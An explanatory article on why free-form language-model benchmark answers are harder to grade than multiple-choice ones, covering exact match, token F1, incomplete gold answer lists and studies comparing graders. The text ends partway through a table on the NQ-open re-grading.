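# Why free-form answers are harder to score than multiple-choice answers, and how incomplete gold answers limit grading accuracy

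## What a grader has to decide

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions and a method for scoring the answers. Researchers run a model on every question, and a grader marks each answer right or wrong, or gives it partial credit. The grader may be a person, a short program that compares strings of text, or a second language model. Researchers report the average mark as the tested model's score, so grading errors change the score even when the model's answers stay the same.

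Most benchmark questions are either multiple-choice, where the model picks from a fixed set of options, usually by letter, or free-form, where it sees no options and answers in its own words. For the grader, the formats differ in their output space, the set of all responses a model could give. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, writes that with a fixed set of labels, two evaluators who agree on the labels and the metric will calculate the same accuracy from the same predictions. A free-text answer could be any of a vast number of word sequences, and a reference answer is often just one of many good ones. Raschka adds that some answers a model writes out itself are still easy to score, such as exact numbers and code that a program can run.

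### One question in two formats

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) opens with the example "What was the city of Beijing previously known as?" The question comes from NQ-open, a benchmark of questions that people typed into Google. The benchmark's makers recorded "Peking" as correct. An answer they record as correct is called a gold answer, and a question's gold answers make up its gold list. A model might instead answer "Jicheng".

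Jicheng is a correct answer, because the first major settlement known on the site was the walled capital of the ancient state of Ji, and Jicheng was one of its names. But the standard grader for such benchmarks is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is the same string as a gold answer after lowercasing both and removing punctuation and articles. "jicheng" and "peking" differ, so the answer scores 0. Token F1, which gives a partial score from 0 to 1 for overlap in words, also gives 0, because the two answers share no words. Even "It was called Peking" gets only 0.4 from token F1. One of its four words matches (a precision of 1/4), the whole gold answer appears (a recall of 1), and the harmonic mean of the two is 0.4.

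The same question could instead offer four options: A. Chang'an, B. Peking, C. Edo, and D. Canton. The correct answer is B. A model that would have answered "Jicheng" now recognizes Peking as a former name of Beijing and picks B. The grader only compares that letter with the key and doesn't have to decide whether "Jicheng" is correct.

The writer of a multiple-choice question still has to check that the wrong options are wrong. If "Nanjing" were one of them, the answer key would be faulty, because the Liao dynasty gave Beijing that name in 938. But checking three options takes much less work than listing every name Beijing has had, including Yanjing, Zhongdu, Dadu, Khanbaliq and Shuntian.

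### The membership test

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, state the grader's task formally. A question Q goes into a model, which returns a response R. The response is one member of S, the set of all possible outputs of finite length. Some subset of S, written A_Q, contains the correct answers to Q. The grader has to decide one thing:

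Is R ∈ A_Q? (Is the response a member of the set of correct answers?)

Chandak and colleagues assume that every response is either true or false, so that A_Q is well defined. This assumption is less secure for the Beijing question. A strict reader could hold that "previously" asks only for the name used just before the present one, which would put Jicheng outside A_Q. Kamalloo and colleagues read the question more broadly. Once people agree on a reading, A_Q is fixed, and the remaining problem is that nobody can write down every answer in it.

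Some answers can be graded without judgment. If A_Q, the set of correct answers to question Q, has only one member, comparing strings is enough. In mathematics, a correct answer may have infinitely many equivalent expressions, but a program can often use symbolic rules to check whether two expressions are equal. Ordinary language also allows many paraphrases, but it has no comparable rules for checking whether they are equivalent.

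So both formats replace A_Q with something small enough to check. A multiple-choice question takes one correct answer a from A_Q, adds some wrong answers from outside A_Q, and shows the model all of them. The response counts as correct only if it picks a. Free-form grading leaves the question unchanged and replaces A_Q with the gold list G. Exact match then tests whether R, after clean-up, is in G. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* that the quality of such an evaluation is "strictly bounded by the completeness" of the list.

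The two replacements differ in what the model sees before it answers. A multiple-choice prompt includes the marked answer among the options, whereas in free-form grading the model answers without seeing G. Any answer in A_Q is correct, but the grader checks the model's answer against G.

### Two ways to lose a right answer

The members of A_Q fall into groups by meaning. One group contains "Peking", the older spelling "Pekin" and the sentence "It was called Peking". Another contains "Jicheng" and "the walled city of Ji", and a third contains "Yanjing". The gold list has one string from the Peking group and none from the other groups.

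Exact match therefore rejects "Pekin" and "Jicheng" for different reasons. "Pekin" is an unrecognised wording of a listed answer, whereas "Jicheng" is an unlisted answer, because the list has neither the name nor anything that means the same. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in a taxonomy of free-form answers. It calls a rewording of the gold answer "equivalent" and a different correct answer "alternative-correct", and ranks both roughly level with a verbatim match. It illustrates alternative-correct answers with the prompt "Name three cities in Europe", to which two people can give correct answers that share no city.

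The distinction matters because the two cases need different fixes. A grader can accept "Pekin" by recognising it as another spelling of the same name, but to accept "Jicheng" it needs a fact about Beijing that the gold list does not supply. Spelling alone does not show which case applies. "Peiping" looks like another spelling of Peking, but it is a separate name, meaning "Northern Peace" where Peking means "Northern Capital". A rule that tolerates small spelling differences might well make the correct decision to accept "Peiping", but only because the two names happen to look alike.

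The same point applies to answer matching, in which a language model sees the gold answer and decides whether the response means the same. Chandak and colleagues write this test as R ≡ a, given Q, where R is the response, a is the gold answer and Q is the question. The test works well for "Pekin". Applied strictly, it should reject "Jicheng", because the question asks for a name and "Jicheng" is a different name from the gold answer.

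A correct answer that the grader marks wrong is a false rejection, whichever of the two reasons lies behind it. The opposite error, a wrong answer that the grader marks correct, is a false acceptance. Exact match seldom commits it, but looser rules do. Consider a substring rule, which accepts any response that contains a gold answer:

| Response | Is it correct? | Exact match | Substring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
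| Peking | Yes, and listed | Accepts | Accepts |
| It was called Peking | Yes, a rewording | False rejection | Accepts |
| Pekin | Yes, a rewording | False rejection | False rejection |
| Jicheng | Yes, but unlisted | False rejection | False rejection |
| Edo | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| Edo, not Peking | No | Rejects | False acceptance |

A bad entry on the gold list can make even exact match accept a wrong answer. *MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024), which presents a benchmark built from the questions of many older ones, reproduces a question about which country Edgar Lungu came to lead in 2015. The question's gold list has sixteen entries, including "Zambian cuisine" and "Health care in Zambia", so a model that answered "Zambian cuisine" would get full marks.

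Coverage is the share of a model's correct answers that are on the gold list or are rewordings of an answer on it. It separates the scoring errors caused by the list from those caused by the comparison. Suppose a model answers the Beijing question correctly ten times, with "Peking" four times, "Pekin" twice, "Jicheng" three times and "Yanjing" once. Coverage is 60%. Exact match accepts only "Peking", giving a score of 40%. A grader that recognised every rewording but relied only on the list would also accept "Pekin", giving 60%. To accept the other four answers, the grader would need a longer list or another source of facts. Coverage also depends on the model, since one that always answered "Peking" would have a coverage of 100% with the same list.

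Real losses can be this large. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had annotators judge two models' answers to questions from three benchmarks, including NQ-open. Of the 141 answers the annotators could classify as correct or incorrect, 115 were correct. Exact match rejected 48 of those 115 and accepted none of the 26 wrong answers, so it would give an accuracy of 48%, compared with 82% from the annotators' judgments. Paraphrases, incomplete gold lists and partly wrong gold answers all contributed to the false rejections. A substring rule cut these from 48 to 19 but accepted 2 wrong answers. The sample is small, but all of exact match's errors were false rejections, and a larger sample would not average out that bias.

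### From response to score

So far the response has been a bare "Jicheng" or a bare "B". Models often write more than that, and a grader has to get from the full response to a score. It takes four steps:

1. The model produces a response.
2. The grader extracts the answer from it.
3. The grader compares the answer with the key or the gold list.
4. The grader turns the result into a score, either 0 or 1 or something in between.

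*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong at each of the middle steps, extraction and comparison. During extraction, a program that looks only for "The answer is X" will miss "Answer: X". Even when the program has found both answers, it must still compare them and work out that "2.00" and "2$" agree.

With multiple choice, nearly all the difficulty should lie in extracting the model's choice from its response. The model may write "B", "(B) Peking" or a paragraph that weighs all four options, but once the grader has the letter, the comparison is trivial. One variant described by Janeiro and colleagues skips extraction. A program computes the probability the model assigns to each option as an answer to the question, and takes the most probable option as the model's choice. A free-form answer usually needs extraction too, but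 the comparison that follows must also handle everything described in the previous section.

Current grading tools reflect these steps. *Standard Scorers*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, lists several graders that work on text alone. One looks for the gold answer anywhere in the response, ignoring upper and lower case by default. Another looks for it at a set position, by default the end. A third extracts an answer with a regular expression, a formula that describes a pattern of characters, and then compares the result with the gold answer. Choosing the wrong grader can cause scoring errors. If the gold answer is "B", the first would accept "C, since Edo was Beijing's old name" because "Beijing" begins with "B".

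A rule parser is a program that extracts and checks answers using fixed string rules. A model grader is a language model that decides whether an answer is correct. In MixEval, Ni and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo differently for the two formats. For multiple-choice questions, it only extracted the option the response had chosen. For free-form questions, it was given the question, the gold answers and the response, and it had to compare the answers and give a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. One worked example in their instructions asks what car was used in the film *Christine*. The gold answer is a 1958 Plymouth Fury, and the response "Christine" gets 0.5.

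Extraction and comparison can fail independently. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told models to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, graded the responses with a rule-based parser, and measured how far each score fell below the score from a model grader, which human annotators agreed with 97.5% of the time. On mathematics problems, Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points, 29.0 of them because the parser found no answer to extract. On questions about a given passage, Gemma-3 27B lost 28.7 points, all in the comparison. On multiple-choice questions, where comparison is easy only if the parser extracts the letter alone, Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points, nearly all after the parser had extracted an answer.

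### Two meanings of "split"

Scores are often reported by split, a word with two senses. Within one dataset, the splits are the parts its makers set aside for training, development and the final test. In a benchmark that mixes several datasets, a split can also be all the questions from one source. Ni and colleagues use both senses. They drew MixEval's 4,000 questions from the development and test splits of existing benchmarks, and they report results on splits such as TriviaQA (31% of the questions) and MMLU (21%). The second sense matters more for grading, because different people made the gold lists for different sources, with different amounts of care.

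Ni and colleagues compared a rule parser with their model grader and found that the rule parser's scores were unstable in both formats, and more so on the free-form splits. They attributed the multiple-choice instability mainly to extraction, since the rules missed some of the many ways models state a choice. They attributed the free-form instability to the size of the output space and to gold lists that were more thorough on some splits than on others.

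## Why option letters are easier to score, and what that ease costs

To grade a multiple-choice answer, researchers only need to know which option the model chose. They can either extract a letter from the model's written response or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters, without generating any text.

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*. They wrote 18 patterns for extracting the letter and tuned them on samples of the models' output. One pattern finds "Answer: A", another finds "(A)." and another finds "correct answer is A". A program tries the patterns in order and takes the first match. If none matches, the program has no letter to compare with the key, and the response scores 0.

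For option-probability scoring they ended the prompt with "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program compares only the tokens for the option letters. Suppose the model gives A 10%, B 42%, C 8% and D 5%, with the other 35% spread over tokens such as "The". The program takes B. In symbols, the chosen option is

ĉ = argmax P(c | question, options, "Answer:"), where c ranges over the option letters.

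This method always returns a letter, so extraction cannot fail. But it only captures what the model would write immediately after "Answer:". Most models now reason in text before they choose, and a probability taken before that reasoning doesn't reflect it.

A variant called cloze scoring drops the letters and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option. This can change the results. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports that on tasks that involve continuing a passage of ordinary language, scores are significantly lower with letters than with cloze scoring.

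### A key with no gaps

With four options, every response counts as A, B, C, D or no valid answer, and the answer key determines the mark for each. The model cannot give an unlisted answer such as "Jicheng", so coverage is 100% by construction.

The question's writer only has to check the options. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about sensor recordings from industrial robots, automates this check. Its options come from a pool of statements, each with a rule that a program can check against the labelled recording. The program then samples the options so that exactly one is true.

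A complete answer key can still contain errors. Experts reviewed part of MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects, and corrected problematic questions to produce a subset called MMLU-Redux. Whether an option is marked correct can also depend on the other options. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) found an option such as "all of the above" or "none of the above" in 78 of 1,140 sampled MMLU questions. When "all of the above" is the right choice, the other options are also true, but the key gives them no credit.

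### When the letter is hard to read

Molfese and colleagues gave MMLU-Redux's 5,700 questions to eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using four prompts. The first left the form of the answer open, the second asked the model to reason and then finish with "Answer: [label]", the third asked for exactly "Answer: [label]", and the fourth showed five solved examples. Four annotators, who did not see the correct answers, then read 1,000 of the responses, 250 for each prompt, and recorded which option the model had chosen.

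The table shows each method's agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100. A score of 100 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. xFinder, tested here in its 8-billion-parameter version, is a language model trained to extract answers.

| Method | Open prompt | Reasoning first | Fixed format | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
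| Option probabilities | 74.7 | not usable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another annotator | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

All three methods work well when the prompt fixes the format, and get worse when the model writes freely. The patterns found no answer in 8.2% of responses when models reasoned first, compared with 0.6% with the fixed format. These misses hid the benefit of reasoning. The models averaged 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% with the fixed format when scored with the patterns, but 60.3% and 58.0% when the same responses were scored with xFinder.

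The extraction method also changed the ranking. On the open prompt, the patterns put Phi-4-mini second of the eight models and Phi-3.5-mini fourth. The two swapped places when xFinder extracted the answers from the same responses.

xFinder makes mistakes of its own. The annotators found no valid answer in 58 of the 1,000 responses, and half of those came from the prompt that asked for reasoning. In one response, the model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe, which was option A, and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". xFinder accepted the B. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 more responses in which the final answer contradicted the reasoning, and xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them as invalid. It's debatable whether this is an error, since a strict examiner might also hold a student to the last line.

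A worse problem is that xFinder sometimes answered the question itself. The researchers gave it responses that only repeated the options and said one of them was clearly right. xFinder still returned a letter for 58.9% of MMLU-Redux questions, and 68.2% of those letters were correct, so a model that never chose an option would have scored about 40%.

The eight models were small, and a 512-token limit cut some responses short. But Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found the same problem when they graded a larger model, Qwen-3 32B, with a rule parser.

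Even when the grader extracts the letter correctly, the model's choice may depend on the order of the options. Hanna and Feng rotated the options so that each one appeared in every position. GPT-4.1 mini scored 81.8% on their MMLU sample, but its choice changed between rotations on 20.3% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B's choice changed on 54.7%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, GPT-4.1 mini's choice changed on only 6.1%. A few of these changes may be random, since hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt. The grader scores each run correctly, but a single run doesn't show whether the model's choice is stable.

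### Points for guessing

A model that picks one of k options at random is right 1/k of the time. If it knows a share p of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is s = p + (1 − p)/k. Solving for p gives the usual correction for chance:

p = (s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Corrected for guessing, a score of 55% on four-option questions becomes (0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 40%. With ten options, the same 55% becomes 50%. A score below 1/k, where k is the number of options, becomes negative. *FactoryBench* applies the correction to each question, so with four options a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1/3. On the first of its four levels, whose questions cover the machine's current state, two of the six language models scored below zero.

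Free-form scores have no such baseline. The possible answers are unbounded, so we can't calculate the expected score of a uniform random guess and subtract it. *FactoryBench* leaves its free-form scores uncorrected and compares them with the other levels mainly by rank. The chance of guessing correctly also varies from question to question, and nobody knows its average. A free-form question that expects "yes" or "no" is easy to guess, but a blind guess at an old name of Beijing will almost always fail.

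Raw multiple-choice and free-form scores are on different scales because guessing raises multiple-choice scores. A model that gets 70% on four-option questions has a score of 60% after correction for guessing. If it also gets 60% on the same questions without options, guessing alone could account for the ten-point gap.

The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses uniformly, but a model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time. *FactoryBench* had a similar problem with questions that ask for a robot's future trajectory. It set the chance level at 25%, but a simple baseline with no language model scored 37.2% even after correction, because a guess that continued the recent trend was much better than a random one.

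### What the options give away

To measure how well a model can guess from the options alone, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They tested it on questions not used in training. The last column below applies the chance correction to their results.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Score without the question | After correction |
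|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and TruthfulQA v2 tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The model did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though ten options should be harder to guess from than four. Chandak and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra options, and wrong options written by a language model seem easier to tell from the right one.

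Some of the clues to the correct option are obvious once pointed out. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas expands. Nine options are numbers followed by "J/K", and the tenth, the correct one, is "0" with no unit. In a biology question, the correct option is a much longer list than any of the others.

These results show that the options contain clues to the answer, but not how much of an ordinary model's score comes from those clues. Chandak and colleagues trained their model to find them. Without that training, the same model got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that is also given the question may not use the clues at all. The 41% includes lucky guesses, so the corrected 34% is a better estimate of how often the clues were enough to find the answer.

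### The same questions in both formats

If the options helped every model equally, multiple choice would inflate the scores but not change the ranking. Two studies tested this by giving models the same questions with and without options, and got different results.

Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many of the questions made no sense without their options or had more than one correct answer, so two annotators kept only specific questions with a single correct answer. This left 493 of 800 sampled MMLU-Pro questions and 126 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. A language model compared each free-form response with the text of the correct option. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond dropped by over 20%, and the best model reached only 60%. Rankings changed on both benchmarks, and some of the changes were statistically significant.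 GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama-4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots that could search the web. The questions came from one day's BBC News reports in six languages, with five options each. After leaving out incomplete data for one chatbot, the researchers had 850 pairs of answers. Three language models graded the free-form answers against the gold answers, accepting paraphrases and close rounding. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the grader. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats with all three graders.

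The choice of grader is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Chandak and colleagues also tried three different graders and saw no significant changes in ranking. The choice of models is a more likely explanation. The models that rose in their study were mostly commercial chat models, and several that fell had openly available weights. Chandak and colleagues suggest that developers tune commercial models for conversation, which would help when there are no options. All six news chatbots were commercial products, so there was no such contrast among them.

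Among the news chatbots, the weakest lost the most. GPT-4o-mini dropped by about 22 points, compared with about 13 for Grok 4 and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro. When weaker models lose more, the gaps between models widen but their order stays the same. The order also had fewer chances to change, because six models form only 15 pairs that could swap places, compared with 136 for 17 models.

The identical ranking is also imprecise, because most chatbots answered only 150 questions in each format. A score near 90% on that many questions has a standard error of about 2.4 points. In the main part of the same study, which used 2,100 multiple-choice questions, the top three chatbots were within two points of each other. With differences that small, keeping the same order across formats is partly luck. Neither study was designed to test these explanations, but the two together suggest that a change of format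 is more likely to reorder models that are close in ability and come from different kinds of developer.

The average score can also stay stable while many verdicts on individual questions change. *ClinEdge* (2026), an expert-graded benchmark of difficult medical cases, gave seven models six cases in both formats. Of the 42 pairs of verdicts, 16 differed. Ten were a fail with options and a pass without, and six were the reverse. The sample is small, and six of those ten came from one case about the cervical spine. Some verdicts would also change if a model answered the same question twice. Still, that one case shows that options can make a question harder, since only one model passed it with options and all seven passed without them.

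### A harder task or a harsher grader?

A lower free-form score can have two causes. The model may give fewer correct answers when it has no options to choose from, or the grader may reject correct answers. Let M be the multiple-choice score, F the reported free-form score and T the share of free-form answers that are really correct. Then

M − F = (M − T) + (T − F)

M − T is the effect of the harder task, and T − F is the net effect of grading errors. If M is 87%, T is 78% and F is 71%, the harder task accounts for 9 points of the gap and grading errors for 7. Most studies report M and F but not T. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) acknowledges that its gap mixes the two causes. Its multiple-choice scores on MMLU were 9.2 points above its open-ended ones, but fixed rules graded the former and a language model graded the latter. Open-ended scores can also be higher. On BBQ, a test of social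 bias, the same models scored 94.3% with options and 99.2% without.

Chandak and colleagues come closest to separating the difficulty of answering without options from errors in grading. They kept only questions with a single correct answer, so few of the lost points can come from correct answers missing from the key. They also found that scores were higher on multiple-choice than free-form versions of mathematics problems, where a program can check free-form answers reliably.

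The models' responses suggest that options help by exposing some mistakes. When a model's result matched none of the options, it typically tried again or checked each option in turn. Free-form questions provide no such signal. Asked the entropy question in free form, Gemma-3 27B answered 2.89 J/K, which is the change for the gas alone. The question asks for the total change, which is 0 because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. None of the ten options was 2.89, so seeing them would have given the model a reason to look for its mistake.

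Searching the web does not remove this advantage. In one multiple-choice question that Suzgun and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5 had to give the rate of gun licences in British Columbia. It didn't find the published rate, so it calculated one from other statistics, got the division wrong, and arrived at about 6,050 per 100,000 people. The closest option was 6,240, which was correct. Without options, it could only have given its own figure.

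The grader's share of the gap in the news study is harder to judge. All three graders agreed on 805 of the 850 answers, but they used the same gold answers, so an omission from those would mislead all three in the same way. One question in the main study asked about India's share of the world's merchant sailors. A BBC Hindi article put it at 7%, while English-language reports gave 10–12%. Three graders with a gold answer of 7% would all reject "10–12%", even if a reader who knew both figures would call it defensible. High agreement therefore shows that the graders applied the rubric consistently, but it doesn't provide an estimate of T.

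Hanna and Feng varied the task and the grader separately. In their experiment a model first wrote an answer in its own words, with the options either visible or hidden. Then either the same model or a fixed procedure matched that answer to one of the options. The fixed procedure looked for identical text, then for one text inside the other, and finally for similarity in meaning as measured by a small language model. GPT-4.1 mini's scores on MMLU were as follows:

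| How the answer was matched to an option | Options visible | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|
| By the same language model | 84.2% | 81.6% |
| By the fixed procedure | 83.4% | 46.7% |

Hiding the options lowered the score by 2.6 points when the language model did the matching and by 36.8 points when the fixed procedure did. Most of the larger drop must come from the matching, because the tested model had the same task in both rows. The 2.6-point drop probably understates how much harder the task became, because the matcher could see the options and may have picked the right one from its own knowledge when the written answer was wrong or vague, as xFinder did.

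### Why evaluators still ask open questions

The UK AI Security Institute relies more on open-ended questions than on multiple choice, despite the extra work. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give two reasons: open-ended questions are closer to how people use chatbots, and they make it harder for a model to reach the right answer by ruling out wrong ones. Both reasons matter to an institute that wants to know what a model could tell someone asking for help with something dangerous, since that person would not supply a list of possible answers.

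The people who write the grading guidance then have to do the work that multiple choice avoids. The institute's responses are typically 100 to 400 words long, and the guidance has to describe what makes an answer correct, partially correct or incorrect. Staff usually collect trial answers and revise the questions and guidance two or three times. A language model then does most of the grading. Under Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's example instructions, it must accept synonyms and longer descriptions with the same meaning, but it must also treat the guidance as exhaustive and use no outside information when marking an answer correct. As with answer matching, a grader that follows these instructions has to reject a correct answer that the writers of the guidance did not anticipate.

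## How many wordings a correct answer can take, and what string rules miss

NQ-open, the benchmark with the Beijing question, also includes the question "when was the 50th star added to the united states flag?" Kamalloo and colleagues count both "July 4, 1960" and "1960" as correct. Even if the gold list had only "July 4, 1960", a model could write that date in many ways.

An answer giving the date July 4, 1960 can put the month or the day first, write "July" or "Jul", and write "4" or "4th", which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 wordings of the full date. Leaving out the day adds two more, "July 1960" and "Jul 1960", and leaving out the month as well adds "1960". The date could also be written in figures as 7/4/1960, 4/7/1960 or 1960-07-04, for a total of 14 wordings.

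The model can give each of these 14 wordings alone, after a preposition, or in a sentence that begins "It was added", "The 50th star was added" or "The 50th star was added to the United States flag". That makes 14 × 5 = 70 responses in ordinary English, or 140 counting versions with and without a full stop. The model could also mention Hawaii or describe the old flag, so the full set has no limit.

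Two of the 14, 7/4/1960 and 4/7/1960, are also ambiguous. An American reads the first as July 4 and the second as April 7, while a British reader does the reverse. A rule that only compares characters cannot determine which date an answer refers to.

### Four string rules and one date

Many later benchmarks took their scoring rules from *SQuAD* (2016), a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Its official scoring script, which Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and datasets) makes available, first cleans up both the response and the gold answer. This clean-up, called normalisation, puts everything in lower case, deletes punctuation and articles, and reduces repeated spaces to one. Exact match then compares the two strings, while token F1 compares their words and ignores the order. If the strings share n words, the precision P, the recall R and F1 are

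P = n / (words in the response)

R = n / (words in the gold answer)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and F1 is 0 when n is 0. If a question has several gold answers, the script keeps the highest score. Researchers still use these formulas: *BOS Summary* (2026) sets out the same ones for its own evaluation.

Containment, the substring rule from the Beijing example, accepts a response if the gold answer appears inside it. *Not One Belief* (2026) uses a looser version that matches whole words and also accepts a response that appears inside the gold answer. The table applies all four rules to five correct responses and one wrong one, with "July 4, 1960" as the only gold answer.

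| Response | After normalisation | Exact match | Token F1 | Gold inside response | Either inside the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 4, 1960. | july 4 1960 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 July 1960 | 4 july 1960 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 7/4/1960 | 741960 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 1960 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| The 50th star was added on July 4, 1960. | 50th star was added on july 4 1960 | 0 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
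| July 4, 1959 (wrong) | july 4 1959 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

The full sentence has eight words after normalisation and shares three with the gold answer, so precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.55. The date in figures scores 0 because the script deletes the slashes instead of replacing them with spaces, which leaves the single word "741960".

Exact match accepts only 2 of the 140 responses counted above, "July 4, 1960" with and without its full stop. One-way containment accepts 10, and two-way containment accepts 12.

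Token F1 scores the wrong answer, July 4, 1959, higher than three of the correct ones. That is the date the flag got its 49th star, and it shares two of its three words with the right date. A researcher has to choose a cut-off to turn token F1 into a right-or-wrong verdict, and any cut-off low enough to accept the full-sentence answer also accepts July 4, 1959.

Two-way containment correctly accepts "1960", but it would also accept "July" or "4", since the gold answer contains both. Both versions also accept answers like "Edo, not Peking". *Not One Belief* uses containment as its main grader, but to catch such cases it also uses a language model to read one system's long answers in full and searches the other systems' answers for negations.

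How many grading errors a loose rule makes depends on the questions. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared automatic graders with human labels. On trivia questions answered by Llama 8B, exact match was among the worst graders, and token F1 with a cut-off of 0.2 was in the middle group. ROUGE-L, an overlap score that accounts for word order, was in the best group with a cut-off of 0.1 and in the middle group with a cut-off of 0.3. A cut-off of 0.1 would be useless for the flag question. It probably works on trivia because many answers are names, and a wrong name usually shares no words with the right one.

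Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers from 2020 to 2026 on measuring the uncertainty of generated text. Of these, 20.9% used exact or fuzzy matching and 28.3% used word-overlap scores. Only 14 of the 61 papers with an automatic grader compared it with human judgments.

### Do the errors cancel out?

The benchmark papers themselves show that these rules are strict. *SQuAD* scored one person's answer to each question against a gold list of other people's answers. Humans scored only 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on token F1, mostly because one person included a phrase that another left out, such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". *Quasar* (2017), another question-answering dataset, reports that human testers lost points for entering "0" where the gold answer was "zero". It calls the metrics "far from perfect" but suggests that comparisons between systems may still be meaningful.

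The number of points a system loses under string rules depends on how it writes its answers. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on the same questions about long conversations with three answering prompts. The model's average token F1 was 18.7% with one prompt, 36.1% with another and 52.9% with a prompt that asked for terse answers. The paper attributes the whole 34-point range to the length of the answers.

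The paper uses the gold answer "Sweden" to illustrate the problem. The response "Sweden" gets a token F1 of 1, while "The country is Sweden" gets 0.40 because "the" is counted as a word. SQuAD's script would drop "the" and give 0.50, so two papers that both report "token F1" may be using slightly different measures.

### The 2023 re-grading of NQ-open

Kamalloo and colleagues measured how this affects a comparison between systems. They drew 301 questions at random from the 3,610 in NQ-open's test set and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten searched Wikipedia and worked from the passages they found. One of these, DPR, was extractive, meaning it copied its answer from a passage. The remaining two systems were versions of InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI language model, and answered from memory. One received only the question, and the other first received 64 sample questions with their answers.

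The 12 systems produced 1,490 distinct answers. Two of the paper's authors judged every answer, using a search engine. They didn't know which system had written an answer or whether it was on the gold list. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), mostly for questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date. A third annotator settled the disagreements. The researchers then added every accepted answer to the gold lists and scored the systems again.

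| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Human grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 27.5% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 50.5% | 75.8% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 52.3% | 58.8% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 61.2% | 73.1% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 62.6% | 73.1% |

The six systems not shown all searched Wikipedia and gained between 15 and 20 points. InstructGPT without examples gained almost 59 points, which took it from last place to a tie for fourth. DPR gained 13 points and dropped from tenth to last.

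The two InstructGPT rows show how much of this is due to answer style. The 64 examples raised the exact-match score by 21.3 points but the human score by only 4.4, so the model seems to have learned mostly to answer briefly.

The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. Tau with the human ranking was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for token F1. The twelve systems form 66 pairs. Exact match and the human ranking agreed on the order of 39 pairs and disagreed on 24, and the other 3 involved ties, so exact match's tau is (39 − 24)/66, or about 0.23.

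InstructGPT accounts for 17 of those 24 reversals. Among the ten systems that searched Wikipedia, tau is about 0.66. So the hope in *Quasar* was fairly reasonable for the systems of its time, which wrote in similar ways, but it failed once some systems answered in sentences.

With 301 questions, each human score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which makes the order of the top few systems uncertain but can't explain a 59-point gain. The systems are old, but in 2026 Feng and colleagues found that exact match still rejected 42% of correct answers.

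### Wording or a missing answer?

Exact match rejected 493 of the distinct answers that the annotators accepted. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted these by cause. The last column of the table uses the earlier distinction between rewordings of a listed answer, such as "Pekin", and answers missing from the list, such as "Jicheng".

| Cause | Share | Example | Wording or missing? |
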